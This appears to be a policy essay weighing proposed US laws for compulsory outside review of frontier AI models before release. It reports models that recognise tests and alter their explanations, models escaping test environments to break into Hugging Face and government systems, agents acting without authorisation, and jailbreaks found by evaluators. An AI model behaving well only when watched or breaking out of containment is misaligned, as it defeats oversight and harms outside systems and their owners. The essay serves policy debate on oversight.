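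### What Anthropic and Demis Hassabis propose

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

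Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)).

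Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's proposal could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 support his argument, because the government imposed them without first persuading a judge that a catastrophe was near. Anthropic could answer that the government acted in response to a narrow bypass, and that a judge would have prevented an unnecessary shutdown. But Anthropic was proposing to limit a power that the government had used to suspend Anthropic's own models.

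On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal that goes further. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and states could adopt stricter rules than the federal government, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Amodei calls the proposal "an early outline", and it is not yet a bill.

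Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. It remains a proposal.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Timing | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 to 60 days before release | NSA, through its recommendations | In House committees |
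| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Announced 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations | Continuing assessments (July version) | Secretary of commerce | Revised by Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use and release | Secretary of commerce | Discussion draft |
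| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Periodic | A federal judge, at the department's request | Private draft |

### A model that is ready on 1 March

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force, and a developer submits a covered model to the NSA on 1 March, the day it is ready for release. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April if it extends the review. If the NSA recommends better protection against cyber misuse, the developer must generally make the change before launching. If the NSA hasn't finished by the deadline, the developer may launch anyway.

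The developer could instead submit a nearly finished version on 30 January and still hope to launch on 1 March. But the NSA would then test a version that customers might never get.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess the company continuously, so the developer can launch on 1 March. Suppose a verifier finds a grave danger and the secretary issues a provisional order on 8 March. The order lapses around 22 April. A final order starting that day could keep the model off the market until 21 July, and the secretary could then renew it. The law therefore does not delay the release of a safe model, but in this example a dangerous one is on sale for a week before the secretary acts.

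Anthropic's draft would also allow the launch on 1 March. If an evaluator finished an assessment on 8 March and found an imminent danger, it would have to report by 11 March. The Commerce Department would then prepare a case for the judge, and the model would stay available until the judge ruled or the developer withdrew it. The blocked AI Safety Board bill had a more direct 45-day waiting period, which would have ended on 15 April if it had started on 1 March.

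A week makes little difference if the developer can switch the model off. But if the developer has published the weights, an order on 8 March comes too late, and only a review that finishes before release can prevent the harm.

### Four premises for compulsion

Supporters of compulsory review make their case in different ways, but the argument rests on four premises:

1. Some releases endanger people who neither build nor use the model.
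2. Developers have reasons to test less than the public would want.
3. Outside reviewers can find dangers that developers miss.
4. Voluntary review does not bind a developer that would refuse it.

There is good evidence that releasing a model can endanger people who don't use it. Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in software that millions of people use, and criminals could exploit such a model to attack them. But the damage so far is far below what the bills are meant to prevent. Baker Botts notes that the incidents the leading developers have disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no losses above $1 billion. The case for compulsory review therefore depends on a forecast of greater harm, though a government that waited for a catastrophe to confirm that forecast would act too late.

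The most alarming incidents of 2026 also happened before release, while developers were using or testing models internally. METR had warned that testing at launch misses such dangers. These incidents are a reason to prefer the SAFE AI Act, which requires tests before internal use, to an approval system that applies only when a company wants to sell its model.

In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff says developers might test too little because of the profit motive and a "collective action problem", in which a company that takes more care than its competitors falls behind. Suppose, for example, that a month of review costs a developer $500 million and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The review is worth $1 billion to society, twice what it costs. But if the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the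 damage, the review is worth only $100 million to the company, which will want to skip it.

Real developers do not always act this way. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release although its policy did not require this. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no security incident caused the delay. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could properly test the model's repaired safeguards, and most outside tests with known lengths have been shorter than evaluators consider adequate. This evidence supports the premise as a description of the pressure on developers, though some sometimes resist it.

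A law would help even companies that already admit outside evaluators, because they would not lose customers to rivals that skipped the review. That may be why Amodei, who heads one such company, wants the same duty for its competitors.

There is stronger evidence that outsiders find what developers miss. CAISI found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and SecureBio found that an early GPT-6.2 Astra had almost stopped refusing dangerous requests about DNA orders. OpenAI made repairs after each discovery. CAISI and UK AISI also found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers.

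Outside testers miss things too, as the quick bypass of Fable 5's safeguards showed. The published record probably also makes outside testing look more effective than it is, since everyone involved has more reason to publicize a review that finds a flaw than one that finds nothing. These cases show that outside testers can find specific weaknesses in time for a company to fix them, but nobody has measured how much harm the fixes prevented.

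All these successes came from voluntary cooperation, in which engineers often shared designs and prototypes. A company that is required to cooperate might share only what the law demands and have its lawyers answer the questions. Bank examiners and aircraft inspectors work under those conditions, but they have decades of practice and clearer standards. A law that required access without specifying what it must include could turn a helpful review into a formality.

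Gottheimer argues that voluntary review leaves out developers who refuse it. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, from his office, he welcomes the cooperation that followed the Mythos announcement but says that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Neither argument depends on any American developer refusing all review now, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise later, and the promise then no longer protects anyone.

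The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the voluntary federal framework already amounts to licensing, because the administration has acted against models when it chose to. If so, a statute would change less for leading American companies than its supporters suggest. Its main benefit would be published duties and a right of appeal, in place of pressure that officials can apply or lift at will. The statute would matter more for a developer that did not need the government's goodwill.

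The four premises together support a duty to undergo review, but they do not yet justify giving anyone the power to stop a release. That power is justified only if officials are also better than the developer at judging which models are too dangerous, or at least less tempted to overlook the danger. CAISI's and UK AISI's discoveries are evidence of technical skill, but no regulator has a record of deciding such cases well.

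### What a test result can prove

Critics object that the science of testing is too young to support legal decisions. Evaluators disagree about methods, and nobody has settled how much help a model can give someone building a biological weapon before it is too dangerous to release.

Acting on unreliable tests can block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers examine 200 models, ten of which are dangerous. Their tests catch eight of those ten but wrongly flag 19 of the 190 safe ones. Fewer than a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, and two dangerous models pass. If the government banned every flagged model, it would keep 19 safe models off the market to stop eight dangerous ones. That might be worth it if the dangers were catastrophic, but not if they were modest.

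If a flag leads to a closer examination or a repair rather than a ban, a mistaken flag delays the developer by a few weeks. The immaturity of the tests is therefore a better argument against automatic bans than against compulsory testing. A law could require the tests now but allow a release to be stopped only when several kinds of evidence agree. Waiting for the science to mature is also a problem, because evaluators improve their methods by testing frontier models, and only developers can give them access before release.

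A harder problem is that some models recognise tests. In one of OpenAI's internal safety tests, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved badly in 18.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. But Astra also began to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Some of the improvement might therefore be due to Astra behaving better when it knows it is being watched. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

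When a model recognizes that it is being tested, good results lose much more of their value as evidence than bad ones. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, reviewers learn that it can do so and sometimes will, but if it behaves well, they may learn only how it acts when it suspects a test. A review can therefore give officials a sound reason to delay a model, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe. Compulsory review could make this weakness more harmful if customers treated government approval as a guarantee of safety.

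Reviewers depend less on staged tests if they can also study a model's internal activity, its training and records of its real use. Few voluntary arrangements offer all of this, so compulsory review has an advantage if the law grants that access. Even then, a capable model might behave differently during tests than in real use without any of these methods detecting it.

### Accidents during testing

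Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also entered systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments, Tom's Hardware reports. Ten members of Congress wrote in a letter that OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in for a week, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. They also mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Random Lengths News counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

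These accidents happen partly because of what testers need to find out. A model with all its safeguards may refuse a hacking exercise, so testers remove some. They would learn little from a network that looks nothing like a real one, so they build something realistic. Both choices make the test more informative but also make mistakes more dangerous. Compulsory review would mean more of these tests, run by more organisations.

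Containment can also fail during government testing, as when agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised actions against outsiders. A law that required outside testing but regulated containment only at developers would leave that risk in place.

Opponents of review cannot easily use the incidents as evidence, however, because most happened during developers' own tests, which they would run with or without a law. The incidents also weaken the claim that companies can police themselves, since a company that takes a week to notice a break-in has poor control of its experiments. The members of Congress who signed the letter drew that conclusion and called for independent oversight.

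Laws that require testing should also regulate how the tests are run. They could require developers, private evaluators and government institutes to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, watch them while they run, and stop them quickly if something goes wrong. Several bills contain parts of this. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading companies to be able to shut down or slow their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

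### Who would do the examining

Compulsory review will fail if nobody can carry it out. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The newsletter Policy Gradients, in support of the FRONTIER Act, argues the opposite. It says the industry's specialists have the expertise and the greater capacity, so the government should license them and step in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

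The NSA and private specialists are each suited to part of the work. The NSA has classified knowledge of how states attack computer networks, which no nonprofit can match. METR and Apollo Research have spent years studying whether models deceive their developers, which isn't a traditional task of an intelligence agency. The American AI Security Act assigns the NSA the review of every risk, including biological weapons, and names no role for the private specialists. Dividing the risks among several examiners would use more of the available expertise, as with Astra's separate biology and cyber reviewers.

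Limited government capacity is a serious weakness of all the bills, because CAISI has a small budget and no permanent head. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar complaint about that bill's new under secretary of commerce, who would have to license verifiers, write rules and receive incident reports. The bill would give that official 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and substantial changes to models, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

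Shortages of evaluators would be less severe if the law covered only a handful of companies, as most of the proposals do. Anthropic's policy framework, for example, covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts explains. A legal duty would also create steady demand for evaluators and give people a reason to train for the job. Training them would take years, and a firm deadline could produce hurried reviews in the meantime. The rule that lets a developer launch when the NSA is late protects the company from delays caused by a shortage, but exposes the public to the risks of a model whose review is unfinished.

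### Capture and secrecy

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sees a conflict of interest in the debate. He told Tom's Hardware that many worries about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A law that made open models expensive or impossible to release would protect the companies now asking for regulation.

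Revenue thresholds partly answer this objection, because they put the burden on the largest firms and spare most competitors. They do not prevent a second kind of capture, in which examiners come to depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as Illinois will. Making the fee independent of the result removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable review, but evaluators would still want to be hired again.

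The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. Those reports would reveal a loss of independence but not correct it. A safer arrangement would have a public body assign the examiner and pay it from a levy on all large developers. The SAFE AI Act avoids private fees by using government evaluators, although they could also hope for well-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

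The standards used in a review matter as much as the fees. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares compulsory verification to an independent crash test and says that CAISI, not the company, would define acceptable risk under the Obernolte–Trahan bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill has no binding federal standards. Without them, a verifier could end up checking a company against limits the company set itself.

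Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). In their letter (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), they asked which officials decide, whether independent experts can help set the benchmarks, and how a company can reply to an adverse finding. Their questions concerned the voluntary review, but a compulsory review by the NSA could raise the same ones with more at stake.

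An agency could keep its hacking tests secret and still publish who examined a model, which categories of risk they studied, how long they had, and whether the agency asked for changes. Compulsory review makes this easier in one respect, because a developer can no longer threaten to stop cooperating if the results are published.

### Delay and foreign open models

If open-weight rivals are four months behind American developers, the 30-to-60-day review in the American AI Security Act could use up a quarter to half of that lead before each launch. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

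The comparison exaggerates the loss. A developer can keep training its next model while the NSA examines the finished one, so the delays do not add up from one generation to the next. It can also avoid much of the wait by submitting a late version before the planned launch. The delay sets a company back more when the law covers internal use, because the company then cannot use the new model to speed up its own research. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days to slow that process.

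Foreign open-weight models reduce the benefits of review as well as adding to its drawbacks. If an American agency keeps a dangerous model off the market and a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one four months later, the review has delayed criminals by four months. That delay could still be useful. Anthropic's partners used the weeks before the wider release of a Mythos-class model to find and fix software flaws. But a delay helps only if defenders know what is coming and use the time, which is a reason to combine review with early access for defenders.

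An American law could also apply to foreign developers that do business in the United States, though it could not remove weights published elsewhere. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by stopping shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. Those measures might give American companies time for a review, but they would also help Anthropic against its competitors, so they do not dispel von Thun's suspicion. The argument from competition is strongest against long reviews of models whose abilities are already freely available. It is weaker for a model well beyond anything on the market, because such a model adds the most danger and rivals are furthest from matching it.

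### Rules that go out of date

Congress could write today's poor review methods into law. A statute that required a certain benchmark would keep developers running it long after their models had mastered it. One that used a fixed amount of training computation to decide which models to review would miss those that better training methods had made dangerous with less.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, the under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Raising the threshold makes sense if ordinary models grow larger without becoming dangerous. But if a developer found a way to build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computation, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

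Congress can reduce the problem by writing the duty into the statute and requiring a regulator to set the methods and revise them. The EU has done something like this by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art. But developers cannot know exactly what the regulator will demand next year, and a regulator short of staff might never revise the methods.

Under Hassabis's proposal, a standards body could try out its methods while participation is voluntary, discard those that fail, and make the rest compulsory. This answers the complaint that the tests are immature better than an immediate approval system does. But it gives no protection against a developer that refuses review during the voluntary stage, and it depends on somebody ending that stage. Congress could set the end date in the original law. Otherwise, developers that were comfortable with voluntary review would have a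 say in when it became compulsory.
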